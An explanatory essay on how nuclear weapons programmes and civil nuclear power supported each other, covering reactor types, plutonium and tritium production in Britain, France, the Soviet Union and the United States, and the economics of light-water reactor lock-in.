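# Nuclear weapons programmes and civilian nuclear power: who sustained whom, and what it shows about dual-use technology

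## What links power reactors to weapons, and the two claims at issue

Nuclear power stations use the heat from splitting atoms to generate about 9 per cent of the world's electricity. In November 2026, the *Reactor Database* of the World Nuclear Association, the industry's trade body, listed 443 operable reactors and 82 under construction. Nuclear weapons draw on the same physics. The United States built its early reactors during the Second World War to make plutonium for bombs, and commercial-scale power stations followed in the 1950s. Several governments have since run weapons and power programmes side by side, sometimes in the same plants, and people still disagree about which programme depended on which.

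Nuclear technology is a standard example of dual-use technology, meaning equipment or knowledge that serves both civilian and military purposes. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (Barnard et al., 1946) advised the US government that peaceful and military atomic development were "in much of their course interchangeable and interdependent", and concluded that inspection alone could never keep the two separate.

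Export-control officials use the term more narrowly. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, a club of exporting states, keeps one list for reactors, reprocessing plants and equipment made specially for them. It keeps a separate list of "dual-use" items, which covers other goods that could make a major contribution to a bomb, according to the *Safeguards Glossary* (2022) of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). (Safeguards are the system under which IAEA inspectors check that states do not divert civil nuclear material to weapons.) In this narrow sense, a precision machine tool can be dual-use, but a power reactor is classed as nuclear. The broad sense suits a history of nuclear power better because the reactor itself is then the main example.

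### Heat, plutonium and enriched uranium

A reactor keeps a chain reaction going at a steady rate. A neutron strikes a nucleus of uranium-235 and splits it, which releases heat and more neutrons, and some of those neutrons split other nuclei. Water or gas carries the heat away to make steam, which drives a turbine.

About 0.7 per cent of natural uranium is uranium-235, and nearly all the rest is uranium-238. Uranium-238 rarely splits in an ordinary power reactor, but it absorbs neutrons. After absorbing one, a uranium-238 atom decays in two steps into plutonium-239, which splits about as readily as uranium-235. Every uranium-fuelled reactor therefore makes plutonium. Much of it splits inside the reactor and supplies about a third of the fuel's energy, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power Reactors*. The rest comes out with the used fuel. A large reactor of the most common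 type discharges about 25 tonnes of fuel a year, which the World Nuclear Association says contains up to 290 kilograms of plutonium.

Nuclear weapons need fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction, and ordinary reactor fuel is too dilute. A state can concentrate the uranium-235 or extract plutonium from used fuel, and civil nuclear industries have their own reasons to do both.

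Enrichment raises the share of uranium-235. It is hard because the two kinds of uranium are almost identical in chemistry and weight. *Fissile Materials Basics* (Union of Concerned Scientists, 2009) calls it the main barrier to a uranium weapon. *Global stocks and production of fissile materials, 2024* (Friess, Kütt and colleagues) reports that most power reactors use uranium enriched to 5 per cent or less, while weapon-grade uranium is usually above 90 per cent. Regulators draw the line between low and high enrichment at 20 per cent. That line is partly a convention, since Friess and colleagues note that uranium somewhat below it could in theory be used in a weapon. Some proposed small reactors would run on fuel in that range. An operator could also reconfigure a commercial enrichment plant to make bomb material, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists.

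Reprocessing is the chemical separation of plutonium and uranium from used reactor fuel. The chemistry is easier than enrichment because plutonium and uranium are different elements, but used fuel is so radioactive that the work needs heavy shielding and remote handling. This technique, too, was first used for weapons. The United States first separated plutonium in its wartime bomb project, and eight other countries later did so for weapons, according to *Plutonium separation in nuclear power programs*, a report by the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts. Civilian separation started only in the 1960s, to recycle plutonium as fuel.

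A uranium weapon requires an enrichment plant but no reactor. A plutonium weapon requires a reactor and a reprocessing plant, but no enrichment if the reactor runs on natural uranium. For accounting purposes, the IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, or 8 kilograms of plutonium. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, warns against reading these figures as the minimum for a bomb; they are used to set how often inspectors must visit. One large power reactor discharges about 36 significant quantities of plutonium a year, all of which stays in the used fuel until someone reprocesses it.

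Sources disagree about whether that plutonium would be any good for weapons. The longer fuel stays in a reactor, the more of its plutonium-239 turns into heavier isotopes that weapon designers do not want. Weapon-grade plutonium is more than 90 per cent plutonium-239, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for typical power-reactor plutonium. The World Nuclear Association, a trade body, calls reactor-grade plutonium "entirely unsuitable" for a bomb. Friess and colleagues say it is weapon-usable, and the Union of Concerned Scientists agrees. The trade body has the weaker case, and the IAEA's rules treat nearly all plutonium, whatever its grade, as directly usable in explosives. But designers do prefer the purer grade, and that preference did much to shape the reactors that weapons states built.

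Highly enriched uranium has remained overwhelmingly a military product, while civil reprocessing has accumulated more plutonium than the world's arsenals now hold. *The 2025 update on fissile material stocks* (IPFM, 2026) reports that at the start of 2025 there were about 1,240 tonnes of highly enriched uranium, of which some 1,100 tonnes were in weapons or available for them. There were about 570 tonnes of separated plutonium, of which only 140 tonnes were in weapons or available for them. Britain, France, Russia and Japan own roughly 325 tonnes of plutonium that they class as civilian, more than twice that 140 tonnes.

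Warheads also use tritium, a radioactive form of hydrogen that boosts their yield. Reactors make it. Half of any stock decays in about 12 years, so a state that relies on tritium has to keep replacing what decays.

### Reactor types

Engineers classify reactors by their fuel, by the coolant that carries off the heat, and by the moderator, a material that slows neutrons so that they split more uranium. Ordinary ("light") water is cheap and can serve as both coolant and moderator, but it also absorbs neutrons, so the fuel needs extra uranium-235 to compensate. Graphite and heavy water (water made with deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen) absorb far fewer neutrons, so a reactor moderated with either can run on natural uranium. The World Nuclear Association and the IET's *Nuclear Reactor Types*, a fact sheet from a British engineering institution, describe the main commercial designs.

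| Type | Coolant | Moderator | Fuel | Refuels while running | Operable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light-water, pressurised | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Low-enriched uranium | No | 313 |
| Light-water, boiling | Ordinary water | Ordinary water | Low-enriched uranium | No | 60 |
| Heavy-water (such as Canada's CANDU) | Heavy water | Heavy water | Natural uranium | Yes | 47 |
| Gas-graphite, first British form (Magnox) | Carbon dioxide | Graphite | Natural uranium | Yes | None since 2015 |
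| Gas-graphite, later British form (AGR) | Carbon dioxide | Graphite | Low-enriched uranium | Yes, by design | 8 |
| Water-graphite (the Soviet RBMK) | Ordinary water | Graphite | Low-enriched uranium | Yes | 7 |

The column on refuelling matters most for weapons. To get weapon-grade plutonium, operators take the fuel out early, before the heavier plutonium isotopes build up. In a light-water reactor, they must shut the plant down and open the pressure vessel. Utilities normally do this every 12 to 24 months and replace a quarter to a third of the fuel each time. Doing it far more often would make the plant impractical as a source of electricity. The heavy-water and graphite designs hold their fuel in many separate channels, and operators can refuel one channel while the others keep working. Such a reactor can produce weapon-grade plutonium while generating electricity for sale.

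A reactor of this kind need not have a military purpose. The IET fact sheet lists refuelling while the reactor is running as a commercial advantage, because the station loses less time to shutdowns. Canada developed CANDU and never built a bomb. IEER's *Types of Nuclear Reactors* notes that a reactor's coolant and moderator do not determine its purpose. The distinction between civilian and military use is less clear for Magnox reactors. Their operators typically had to reprocess used fuel within a year for operational reasons, so even a station run purely for electricity sent plutonium to a separation plant.

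Navies wanted a different kind of reactor, one small enough to fit inside a submarine's hull. A reactor needs no air, so it can drive a submarine under water for months. The World Nuclear Association gives the core of a typical pressurised-water power reactor as 3.4 metres across and 4.2 metres high, and that of the first gas-graphite type as 14.0 metres across and 7.6 metres high, about thirty times the volume. Naval reactors cannot be refuelled at sea, so designers aim for more than a decade between fuel changes.

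Military demand therefore pulled reactor design in opposite directions. Plutonium producers wanted easy, frequent access to the fuel, while submarine builders wanted a small core that stayed shut. The RBMK grew out of Soviet plutonium-production reactors, and the pressurised-water reactor was first developed to power submarines. Designs of naval origin now generate about 85 per cent of the world's nuclear electricity, and nine of the ten reactors that most recently joined a grid are pressurised-water types.

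### The two claims

This shared origin has led to two claims. The first is that military demand created, shaped and paid for civilian nuclear power. The second is that civilian nuclear industries serve as a base for weapons and naval capability. The claims describe support in opposite directions, but both can be true, perhaps of different countries or decades.

Stirling and Johnstone (2018), in *A Global Picture of Industrial Interdependencies Between Civil and Military Nuclear Infrastructures*, connect the two. They ask why a few governments remain intensely attached to nuclear power when, in their account, it costs more than wind and solar power and is losing ground. They argue that countries with nuclear submarines need engineers, suppliers and research that naval orders alone can hardly sustain, and that a civil nuclear industry helps to sustain these. They concede that inertia and national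 prestige also play a part.

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from the word "sustained". It can mean that the military started civil nuclear power, determined its reactor designs, paid for it, or kept the industry going once it was uneconomic. One of these claims can be true without the others, so each needs its own comparison with what would otherwise have happened.

Testing the claim about origins means comparing what happened with a world that had no bomb project. War broke out within a year of the discovery of fission at the end of 1938, so there was almost no peacetime in which to observe a civil effort. From production histories we can learn which plants made weapon material, when, and on whose orders, but not whether a purely civil programme would have arrived ten years later, forty years later, or never. Other technologies with early military buyers are only a rough guide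 to what is normal.

Answering the question about design requires imagining a world with nuclear power but different reactors. Stirling and Johnstone argue that no major commercial design began as an attempt at the safest or cheapest civil reactor. Engineering history can support that claim about the designs' origins. Showing that those origins did harm also requires a rival design that was workable at the time, and reason to think it would have prevailed if the navy had not given its competitor a head start. Economists use the term lock-in for cases where an early lead makes a technology hard to displace, even if a rival could have become better.

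Accounts can show what a government paid, but they can't settle whether the payment was a cross-subsidy, in which one activity bears costs that belong to another. The comparison here is with a hypothetical civil industry that paid the full cost of its own research, fuel and plants, and got no military price for its plutonium. But when one reactor produces both electricity and plutonium, no accounting rule determines how much of the shared cost belongs to each. Savings from making the two products together (economies of scope) can therefore look like a subsidy in either direction, depending on how the accountant divides that cost.

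Survival is the most contested of the four. The right comparison is with the same country, in the same electricity market, without warheads or submarines. The premise that reactors lose money also needs checking in each country, because a power station that is unprofitable in Britain may be a sensible purchase in China. Official and industry documents can show what ministers and companies argued, but a company that wants public money has every reason to invoke national security, whether or not the argument influenced any decision. Comparisons between countries avoid that problem, but there are few nuclear-armed states, and several of them are also large economies with big grids, which would make them likelier to build reactors anyway.

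The second claim depends on Stirling and Johnstone's distinction between material and industrial links. Material links involve fissile material, tritium and the plants that make them, while industrial links involve shared skills, suppliers, research, training and regulators. Inspectors can weigh plutonium and seal a store, but nobody has a comparable way to track a welder or a reactor physicist who moves from a power company to a submarine yard. A government can cut one kind of link and keep the other, as the United States partly did when it ended civilian reprocessing in 1972 but kept its nuclear power industry.

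The test of a material link is whether the weapons programme could have obtained its material elsewhere, and at what cost or delay. The test of an industrial link is whether the military could have kept its workforce and suppliers without civil orders, and at what cost. Israel and North Korea built weapons without civil nuclear power, so a domestic power industry is not essential. Stirling and Johnstone reply that both countries drew on nuclear industries abroad. That is a fair point, but it greatly broadens the meaning of "base" to include other countries' industries.

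"Base for weapons" also means something different in a country without a bomb. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, describes the usual fear that a power programme may supply the means to build weapons, strengthen the motive, or provide political cover for buying sensitive equipment. Friess and colleagues would agree, at least in part, that it supplies the means, since every state with a reactor or an enrichment plant has some capability to make weapon material. (Scholars use the term "nuclear latency" for the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly.) Miller objects on political grounds, because power programmes attract foreign intelligence agencies and inspectors and give a state more to lose from sanctions.

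The ideal test of these views would compare the same state with and without its power stations. National case histories can trace how a government got its material and what its leaders intended. But if researchers study only the countries that built bombs, they miss all those that built power stations and never tried to build a bomb, a gap that Miller finds in earlier qualitative work by Matthew Bunn and Fred McGoldrick. Statistical studies can include both groups, but they have few weapons programmes to work with. Governments also choose their own reactors, and one that already wants a bomb may order a power station for that reason. The power station would then appear in the data to have caused an ambition that came before it.

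## Power reactors that made material for weapons

Britain, France, the Soviet Union and the United States all built reactors that made plutonium for warheads while supplying electricity. In its *Global Fissile Material Report 2010*, the International Panel on Fissile Materials estimated how much plutonium each country made, using official declarations, reactor power levels and fuel data. The totals for Russia and France are less certain because, unlike Britain and the United States, they have not published figures to check the estimates against.

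Making weapon-grade plutonium in a power reactor takes more fuel for the same amount of electricity. In Britain's first power reactors, operators who wanted weapon-grade plutonium removed the fuel after it had produced about 400 megawatt-days of heat per tonne. When the priority changed to electricity in 1964, they left it in until it had produced about 4,500. The same amount of electricity therefore took about eleven times as much fuel when plutonium had priority, and all that fuel had to go through a reprocessing plant. So it matters which product had priority, and that could change during a reactor's life.

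### Britain

Britain's weapons programme formally began in January 1947. Its first plutonium came from the Windscale Piles, two air-cooled reactors on the Cumbrian coast that generated no electricity. The IPFM estimates that they made about 350 kilograms of plutonium before a fire closed both in October 1957.

Queen Elizabeth II opened Calder Hall, a station with four Magnox reactors, on 17 October 1956. Engineers designed it primarily to make weapon-grade plutonium, according to the Institution of Mechanical Engineers' *Atomic weapons research and nuclear power industry*. The Nuclear Decommissioning Authority, the public body responsible for dismantling the station, presents it as a civil landmark in *Decommissioning the world's first commercial nuclear power station*. Running at 200 megawatts of heat in military mode, one Calder Hall reactor would have made about 184 grams of plutonium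 a day at the production rate given by the International Panel on Fissile Materials, enough for a four-kilogram warhead roughly every three weeks. A copy of the station, also with four reactors, started up at Chapelcross in southern Scotland in 1958.

The government made these decisions, and a single state body, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, carried them out. From 1954 it ran the reactors, the reprocessing plant and the weapons laboratory at Aldermaston. In *Plutonium and Aldermaston*, its official history of 2000, the UK government acknowledged that the civil and military programmes "to some extent were entwined" in the early years, and added that nobody then thought this significant.

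The IPFM estimates that Britain produced about 4.0 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, including 3.35 tonnes from Calder Hall and Chapelcross. It assumes that weapons work accounted for 20 per cent of Calder Hall's lifetime energy output and 10 per cent of Chapelcross's. It calls these fractions crude and chose them to be consistent with the stock that Britain has declared. If they are roughly right, the two stations spent most of their lives as ordinary power stations but still supplied more than four-fifths of the country's weapon-grade plutonium.

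The government also wanted the option of using the later, purely civil stations for military purposes. On 17 June 1958 the Ministry of Defence announced that the new power stations programme would include production of plutonium suitable for weapons "as an insurance". Lowry, a critic of the industry, quotes the announcement in *Letter sent to the Daily Mail* (2016) and points out that it did not come from the ministry in charge of civil nuclear power. Lowry adds that the first station at Hinkley Point did serve military production.

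The amounts appear to have been small. According to the IPFM, the first fuel from five nominally civilian Magnox reactors went towards the military stockpile and probably contributed 0.2 to 0.3 tonnes, at most 8 per cent of the total. The official history found no diversion of civil plutonium to weapons, on the grounds that Aldermaston sent about 2.4 tonnes more to civil research sites than it received from them. This is weak evidence, because a net balance can't show where any particular batch went, and the government's reviewers did not examine the reactors' discharge records. They also acknowledged that nobody could trace individual atoms, because Sellafield (the later name for Windscale) had reprocessed civil and military fuel together.

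Civil plutonium played a larger part in Britain's exchanges with the United States. In three barters under a 1958 defence agreement, Britain sent about 5.4 tonnes of plutonium and received 7.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium and 6.7 kilograms of tritium, all for defence use.

| Barter | Years | Plutonium sent | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1960–69 | 0.5 tonnes | Calder Hall and Chapelcross |
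| B | 1964–69 | 4.1 tonnes | Included plutonium from civil Magnox stations |
| C | 1975–79 | 0.8 tonnes | Calder Hall and Chapelcross |

According to delivery records, Sellafield sent Aldermaston about 2.3 tonnes of plutonium in the twelve financial years to March 1964 and 6.9 tonnes in the next six. Those figures include recycled residues and material for civil research, but the Barter B trade was the largest single reason for the increase.

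In 1964 the United States promised not to use British civil plutonium in weapons, and the British government accepts that the United States kept this promise. But the promise did not cover what Britain received in exchange, and Britain used plutonium from civil power stations to help obtain enriched uranium and tritium for its own defence programme.

Electricity had priority at Calder Hall and Chapelcross from 1964, but the government kept both as stand-by plants for defence. Chapelcross made tritium. Calder Hall returned to making weapons plutonium from time to time until 1989, according to the IPFM. Bellona (2002), a Norwegian environmental group, dates the later runs to 1978–79 and 1986–89 and says the last produced 400 kilograms, though it presents the dates and quantity only as what people believe. The official delivery table fits the dates better than the quantity. It records almost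 no plutonium going to Aldermaston for three years from April 1986, then about 1.27 tonnes between 1989 and 1996, some of which may have come from earlier production. In April 1995 the foreign secretary announced that Britain had stopped making fissile material for explosives.

Britain's civil programme depended almost entirely on the military one for its first reactor design, Magnox. Kenneth Jay, in an account of Calder Hall quoted by Lowry, described the military plants there as prototypes for civil ones and thought it "wrong to pretend" that the civil programme had not benefited. Britain went on to build 18 more Magnox reactors at nine civil sites, and exported one station each to Japan and Italy. The weapons laboratory also supported civil research, sending the Winfrith site fuel containing 2.8 tonnes of plutonium for experiments on reactor design. The civil programme's dependence faded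 as Britain moved from Magnox to a later gas-cooled design and eventually to light-water reactors.

### France

In France, atomic energy officials built production reactors, and so created the option of a bomb, before any elected leader decided to build one. The Commissariat à l'énergie atomique (CEA), the state atomic energy commission, set up a secret committee on nuclear explosives in November 1954, which immediately planned plutonium reactors at Marcoule, near Avignon. The first of them, G1, was producing by 1956. The government adopted a position only after the Suez crisis late that year, and it was ambiguous. The CEA would do preparatory research in case ministers later wanted a weapon. According to the official chronology in CEA (2025), Félix Gaillard, then prime minister, ordered preparations for a test to be held in early 1960, and Charles de Gaulle confirmed the order after returning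 to power in 1958. France exploded its first device on 13 February 1960.

The reactors at Marcoule were mainly for producing plutonium. G1 was small and, according to the IPFM, produced only 125 to 130 kilograms over its life. G2 and G3, which started in 1958 and 1959, were larger and produced most of the plutonium, while also generating electricity for long periods. Until the early 1970s their operators removed the fuel so early that the plutonium was more than 95 per cent plutonium-239, purer than a weapon requires.

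The IPFM estimates that the three reactors produced about 4 tonnes of plutonium in total, well above an earlier independent estimate of 2.9 tonnes. The higher figure relies on fuel data that a French trade union published in 1980. Those data can be right only if G2 and G3 ran at 300 to 350 megawatts through the 1970s, and no other source puts them above 260. According to the same data, fuel stayed in the reactors much longer after 1975, which suggests that by then Marcoule needed to produce less weapon-grade material.

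Électricité de France (EDF), the state power company, built six power reactors of the same gas-graphite family, and French firms supplied a seventh to Spain. The IPFM calculates that these could have contributed up to 1.7 tonnes of plutonium to the weapons stock, but it does not know whether they did. EDF may have objected, or the military may not have needed it. Military reactors had clearly helped to establish the design, but France too abandoned it for light-water reactors. Prestige also mattered, and Stirling and Johnstone cite Gabrielle Hecht's history *The Radiance of France* on this point.

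France's civil and military plants were less separate than the names of its reactors might suggest. In its annual report for 1973, the CEA said it kept down the cost of military material by drawing on civilian programmes, which "themselves have greatly benefited from military programs". The military reprocessing plant at Marcoule began taking EDF's fuel in 1974.

Enrichment connected the two programmes for longer still. The military plant at Pierrelatte enriched uranium to weapon grade in four stages, and in its early years it also made some fuel for power stations. In 1979 Eurodif, a civil enrichment plant on the same site, began supplying the military plant with low-enriched uranium. In 1982 the CEA shut the military plant's first two stages because Eurodif could replace them. From then until 1996, France's highly enriched uranium started out in a civil plant. Counting only plutonium from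 power stations leaves out this connection, which was strongest after France had given up gas-graphite reactors.

### The Soviet Union and the United States

The Soviet programme was far larger, with 14 graphite production reactors at three closed sites. Twelve of them made plutonium, and the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM) estimates their lifetime output at 145 tonnes, plus or minus 8. Most of the early reactors pumped cooling water through the core once and discharged it without using the heat.

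The first dual-purpose reactor, EI-2, started up near Tomsk in Siberia in 1958. Its closed cooling circuit allowed operators to raise steam, and it supplied 100 megawatts of electricity and 300 megawatts of heat for buildings. Its main purpose was still to make plutonium. Four later ADE reactors, three near Tomsk and one near Krasnoyarsk, worked in a similar way, and each of the Tomsk units made about 500 kilograms of plutonium a year. The leaders of the bomb project decided what to build, and according to the IPFM, they constantly pressed for more plutonium.

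After the Cold War, civil demand for heat kept three of Russia's military reactors open, and plutonium became an unwanted by-product. Russia stopped making plutonium for weapons in 1994, but the cities of Tomsk and Zheleznogorsk still needed the reactors' heat. Between then and 2010, when the last one closed, the three reactors produced 15 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium, which Russia had promised the United States not to use in weapons. That is more than Britain and France together are thought to have made for their arsenals.

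The RBMK, the type of reactor that exploded at Chernobyl in 1986, had a graphite stack and fuel channels based on those of these production reactors. It also came from the same design institute, headed by Nikolai Dollezhal, who had led the design of the first Soviet production reactor in the 1940s.

Although military engineering shaped the RBMK, the Soviet weapons programme did not need its plutonium. Dedicated sites produced about 4.5 tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium a year from 1965 to 1990, more each year than Britain made in its whole history. The RBMK also runs on uranium enriched to around 2 per cent, which suits electricity generation better than plutonium production. When engineers put uranium of about that enrichment into a Soviet production reactor in the 1950s, plutonium output fell because there was less uranium-238 to absorb the neutrons. Russia's civil reprocessing plant in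 the Urals has handled fuel from light-water, naval and research reactors, but the IPFM does not list the RBMK among the plant's sources.

The United States built only one large reactor to produce both electricity and plutonium for weapons. The country made its plutonium at government sites, chiefly Hanford in Washington State and Savannah River in South Carolina, and Hanford's first eight reactors generated no electricity. The ninth, the N Reactor, started up at the end of 1963. The Atomic Energy Commission, the federal agency in charge of both weapons and civil nuclear energy, wanted it for plutonium. Its designers gave it a closed cooling circuit so that its steam could drive turbines, and a group of public utilities in the region built a turbine hall beside it. From 1966 the plant could deliver about 860 megawatts, as much as a large commercial station of the period. The government shut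 the reactor down in 1987.

Electricity was a useful by-product at Hanford, and the civil industry did not copy the reactor there. American utilities bought light-water reactors, which were developed from naval designs. The utilities also depended on the military for enriched fuel, but their power stations did not supply the plutonium in American warheads.

### Why the demand for civil plutonium ended

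Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so a state that has made enough for its arsenal can stop production and reuse the plutonium from old warheads in new ones. By the time production ended, each of the three countries below had several times what it needed. The figures are the IPFM's estimates for 2010, in tonnes of weapon-grade plutonium.

| Country | Made for weapons | Production ended | Stock available for weapons | Needed for the arsenal |
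|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 4.0 | 1995 (announced) | 3.2 | Just over 1 |
| France | About 7 | 1992 | About 6 | 1.5 |
| Russia | About 130 | 1994 | 88 | About 25 |

This surplus remains even when an arsenal grows. President Emmanuel Macron announced on 2 March 2026 that France would increase its number of warheads. Catherine Vautrin, the armed forces minister, then told a newspaper that uranium and plutonium from warheads dismantled after the Cold War would be entirely sufficient for the new ones, as the IPFM reported in *France can use its existing stock of fissile materials to produce new nuclear warheads* (2026). A government with enough stored material to expand its arsenal does not need plutonium from its power stations.

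### Tritium from civil reactors

Vautrin made an exception for tritium, which France cannot recover from old warheads in the same way. Both the United States and France have looked to civil power stations to replace the tritium that decays.

The American arrangement dates from May 1999, when the Department of Energy decided to make tritium in reactors belonging to the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a power company owned by the federal government. The Department of Energy's *Amended Record of Decision for the Production of Tritium in Commercial Light Water Reactors* (2023) names the Watts Bar and Sequoyah stations in Tennessee. The department had assessed the effects of putting up to 3,400 rods containing lithium in each reactor for each fuel cycle of about 18 months. When a lithium-6 nucleus absorbs a neutron, it splits into tritium and helium, and the rod holds the tritium until the reactor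 next shuts down to refuel. Because the rods can stay in for the whole cycle, a light-water reactor is far better suited to making tritium than to making plutonium.

The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA) sends the used rods to the Savannah River Site, where workers break them open, heat them to drive out the tritium gas, and load it into containers for warheads. The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which runs the US weapons plants, delivers the filled containers to the military.

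Tritium production is rising. Two reactors at Watts Bar now irradiate the rods, and an NNSA spokesperson described a "substantial increase" in output since 2019, according to Military.com's *US Completes Record Number of Nuclear Weapon-Use Element Extractions* (2026). The NNSA completed 13 extractions in nine months across the 2025 and 2026 financial years. The previous record was eight in twelve months, according to the Savannah River Site's *Delivering for the nation*. An extraction is a batch, not a fixed weight of gas, so these figures show that the plant is working faster but not how much tritium it produces.

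The military also supplies fuel to the station. Uranium used to make tritium has to be "unobligated", meaning that no foreign supplier has been promised it will serve only peaceful purposes, and such uranium is scarce on the market. The NNSA therefore agreed to dilute some of its own highly enriched uranium, a former weapons material, to reactor grade for TVA, according to ExecutiveGov's *NNSA Tennessee Valley Authority partner to down blend highly enriched uranium*. Defense Daily's *NNSA, TVA Forge New Interagency Agreement on Uranium for Tritium Production* identifies the destination as Watts Bar's first reactor, which produces both civilian electricity and tritium gas for warheads.

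France used two dedicated reactors at Marcoule, the Célestins, to make material for weapons until it closed them in December 2009. The IPFM reported at the time that a naval test reactor at Cadarache would take over. In *Déplacement du ministre des Armées à la centrale EDF de Civaux* (2024), the armed forces ministry announced that the two power reactors at Civaux, in western France, would be a further source. Officials had been studying the idea since the 1990s. The government wanted a second supply to keep its options open over the long term, an EDF executive said in Bloomberg's *EDF to produce radioactive material for France's nuclear weapons*. The ministry also argued that using EDF would avoid heavy investment, according to the union statement *Irradiation nucléaire de matériaux à des fins* (FNEM-FO, 2024).

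According to EDF (2024), each Civaux reactor holds 205 fuel assemblies, all with guide tubes for control rods, but only 73 carry such rods. Operators would slide sealed lithium rods into a small share of the empty tubes during refuelling, leave them there for one cycle, and then hand them to the CEA, which would extract the tritium elsewhere. EDF expected no effect on electricity output. It also said there would be no military production at Civaux, which is harder to accept because neutrons in the reactor core would make the tritium that the CEA later collects.

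EDF planned to submit its safety file to the nuclear regulator in September 2024 and to run trials in 2025, but these plans are not evidence that Civaux has produced any tritium. The larger arsenal that Macron announced in March 2026 gives the government more reason to go ahead.

### How many reactors the material link explains

A reactor owes its existence to weapons material only if someone wanted the material before ordering the reactor. That was true of Calder Hall, Chapelcross, Marcoule and the Siberian plants. It was less true of Britain's civil Magnox stations, which were based on a military design and gave the government an "insurance" source of weapons material that it hardly used.

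The reactors at the two tritium stations, Watts Bar and Civaux, were already built or under construction when the stations were given a military role. Watts Bar's first reactor entered service in 1996, three years before the Department of Energy chose it to make tritium. TVA began building the second in the 1970s, though it did not start until 2016. EDF says it picked Civaux partly because the station was fairly new and would be available for a long time. The two stations have four of the world's 443 operable reactors.

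Most other power reactors are light-water reactors, which are poor producers of weapon-grade plutonium, and many are in countries without nuclear weapons. deLeon (1979), in *Advanced Technology and Public Policy*, compared the six countries that had done most to develop their own power reactors, two of which, Canada and West Germany, had no bomb. deLeon treated a parallel military programme as one of seven features that might shape a country's reactor development. Others included an early start, an active scientific community and the money invested. The weapons states had dedicated production reactors by the 1960s and more plutonium than they could use by the 1990s, so a wish for weapons material can't explain why they kept ordering power stations in between.

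The tonnage of weapons material made in civil reactors may understate their military value, because a back-up can be valuable even if it is never used. The British announcement of 1958 and the French one of 2024 both presented civil reactors as a back-up. But that role requires only a few suitable reactors, not a national fleet. France could have built another dedicated reactor for tritium, as it had before, though the ministry argued that using the existing station at Civaux would be cheaper. Saving the weapons programme money is a modest reason to have a nuclear industry.

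A state with no stockpile might get the material for its first bomb from even a small civil or research programme. India's 1974 test used plutonium from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. For the established nuclear powers, Stirling and Johnstone consider the industrial link between civil and military programmes potentially more important today than the supply of material.

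## How the submarine reactor became the standard power reactor

Although few power reactors owe their existence to weapons material, most of those running today are light-water reactors, a type that the United States Navy made workable for its submarines. *Nuclear Power Reactors* (Cowan, 1990) is the best-known economic history of how this happened. Because the navy adopted light water early and developed it heavily, the design had a long lead when a civil market opened and was firmly established there before its rivals were ready. Many people nevertheless considered light water inferior to other designs, which made it a test case for a theory, new at the time, of how a worse technology can win.

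### How an early lead can decide a market

In the standard textbook market, a product's growing popularity makes its inputs more expensive, which limits further growth. Arthur (1983), in *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events*, studied the opposite case, in which a technology improves as more people adopt it because makers correct its faults and build what they have learned into later versions.

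Suppose power companies can buy one of two reactors, A or B. Half the companies, type R, value A at 10 and B at 7. The other half, type S, value A at 7 and B at 10. Each sale of A raises its value to all later buyers by 1, and each sale of B raises its value to them by 2. Companies arrive in random order, cannot wait, and buy whichever reactor is worth more to them at the time.

If *a* is the number of A reactors already sold and *b* the number of B reactors, type S buyers switch to A once 7 + *a* exceeds 10 + 2*b*, which means *a* − 2*b* exceeds 3. Type R buyers switch to B once 2*b* − *a* exceeds 3. Between those limits, R buyers choose A and S buyers choose B, so each R sale raises *a* − 2*b* by one and each S sale lowers it by two. Once it crosses either limit, all later buyers choose the same reactor, and each sale moves it further past the limit. Mathematicians call this a random walk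 with absorbing barriers.

In the next case, a navy buys some A reactors before the first power company arrives. The chances below assume that a company facing a tie chooses the reactor it originally preferred.

| A reactors the navy has bought | Value to type R (A, B) | Value to type S (A, B) | Chance that A captures the market |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10, 7 | 7, 10 | 13% |
| 1 | 11, 7 | 8, 10 | 22% |
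| 2 | 12, 7 | 9, 10 | 37% |
| 3 | 13, 7 | 10, 10 | 61% |
| 4 | 14, 7 | 11, 10 | 100% |

Without naval purchases, this market would usually settle on B, because B improves faster. Four naval purchases of A are enough to prevent this, and the companies end up with the worse reactor even though each chooses sensibly for itself. After 20 sales, A is worth 30 to type R and 27 to type S. If those sales had gone to B, it would be worth 47 to type R and 50 to type S.

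The result becomes harder to undo as more A reactors are sold. Right after the navy's four purchases, a discount of slightly more than 1 would persuade the next S company to buy B, and that one sale would cut A's chance of capturing the market from 100 to 37 per cent. After 20 sales of A, an S company would choose B without a discount only if someone had first paid for nine B reactors and nobody had bought another A in the meantime. Arthur concluded that small subsidies have no effect once a market has locked in.

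In Arthur's model, A and B improve at the same rate. In the example here, B improves faster, which is what makes lock-in so wasteful. Arthur also had in mind "small events", such as the order in which buyers arrive, whereas a naval reactor programme was large, costly and deliberate. The nuclear case therefore fits what the theory says about lock-in much better than what it says about accident.

Lock-in also depends on how long a technology keeps improving with experience. Arthur found that two technologies can share a market if those gains level off. He gave power generation as a field where sharing was likely, since most ways of making electricity use inputs that become scarcer as demand for them grows. But he was comparing whole methods of generation, and his point does not carry over to rival reactor designs if most of what engineers learn from one design is useless for another.

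### Learning what a reactor is worth

In Arthur's model, buyers know what each technology is worth at the time they choose, but the first buyers of power reactors lacked that knowledge. Cowan therefore considered another kind of learning, in which experience with a technology both improves it and reveals how good it is.

Statisticians call this problem the multi-armed bandit, after a gambler choosing among several slot machines with unknown odds. With each pull, the gambler may win money and learns something about that machine but nothing about the others. A gambler who has done well on one machine has a reason to stay with it, even if an untried machine is better.

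Suppose a power company knows that a light-water reactor is worth 10. A rival design has an even chance of being worth 14 or 4, so on average it is worth 9. A company that needs one reactor will buy light water. A government planning 20 reactors should try the rival first. If it turns out well, the government builds 19 more and gets a total of 280. If it turns out badly, the government switches to light water and gets 194. The average is 237, against 200 for building only light water. A company buying one plant would bear the whole risk of the trial, while most of the benefit would go to companies that bought later.

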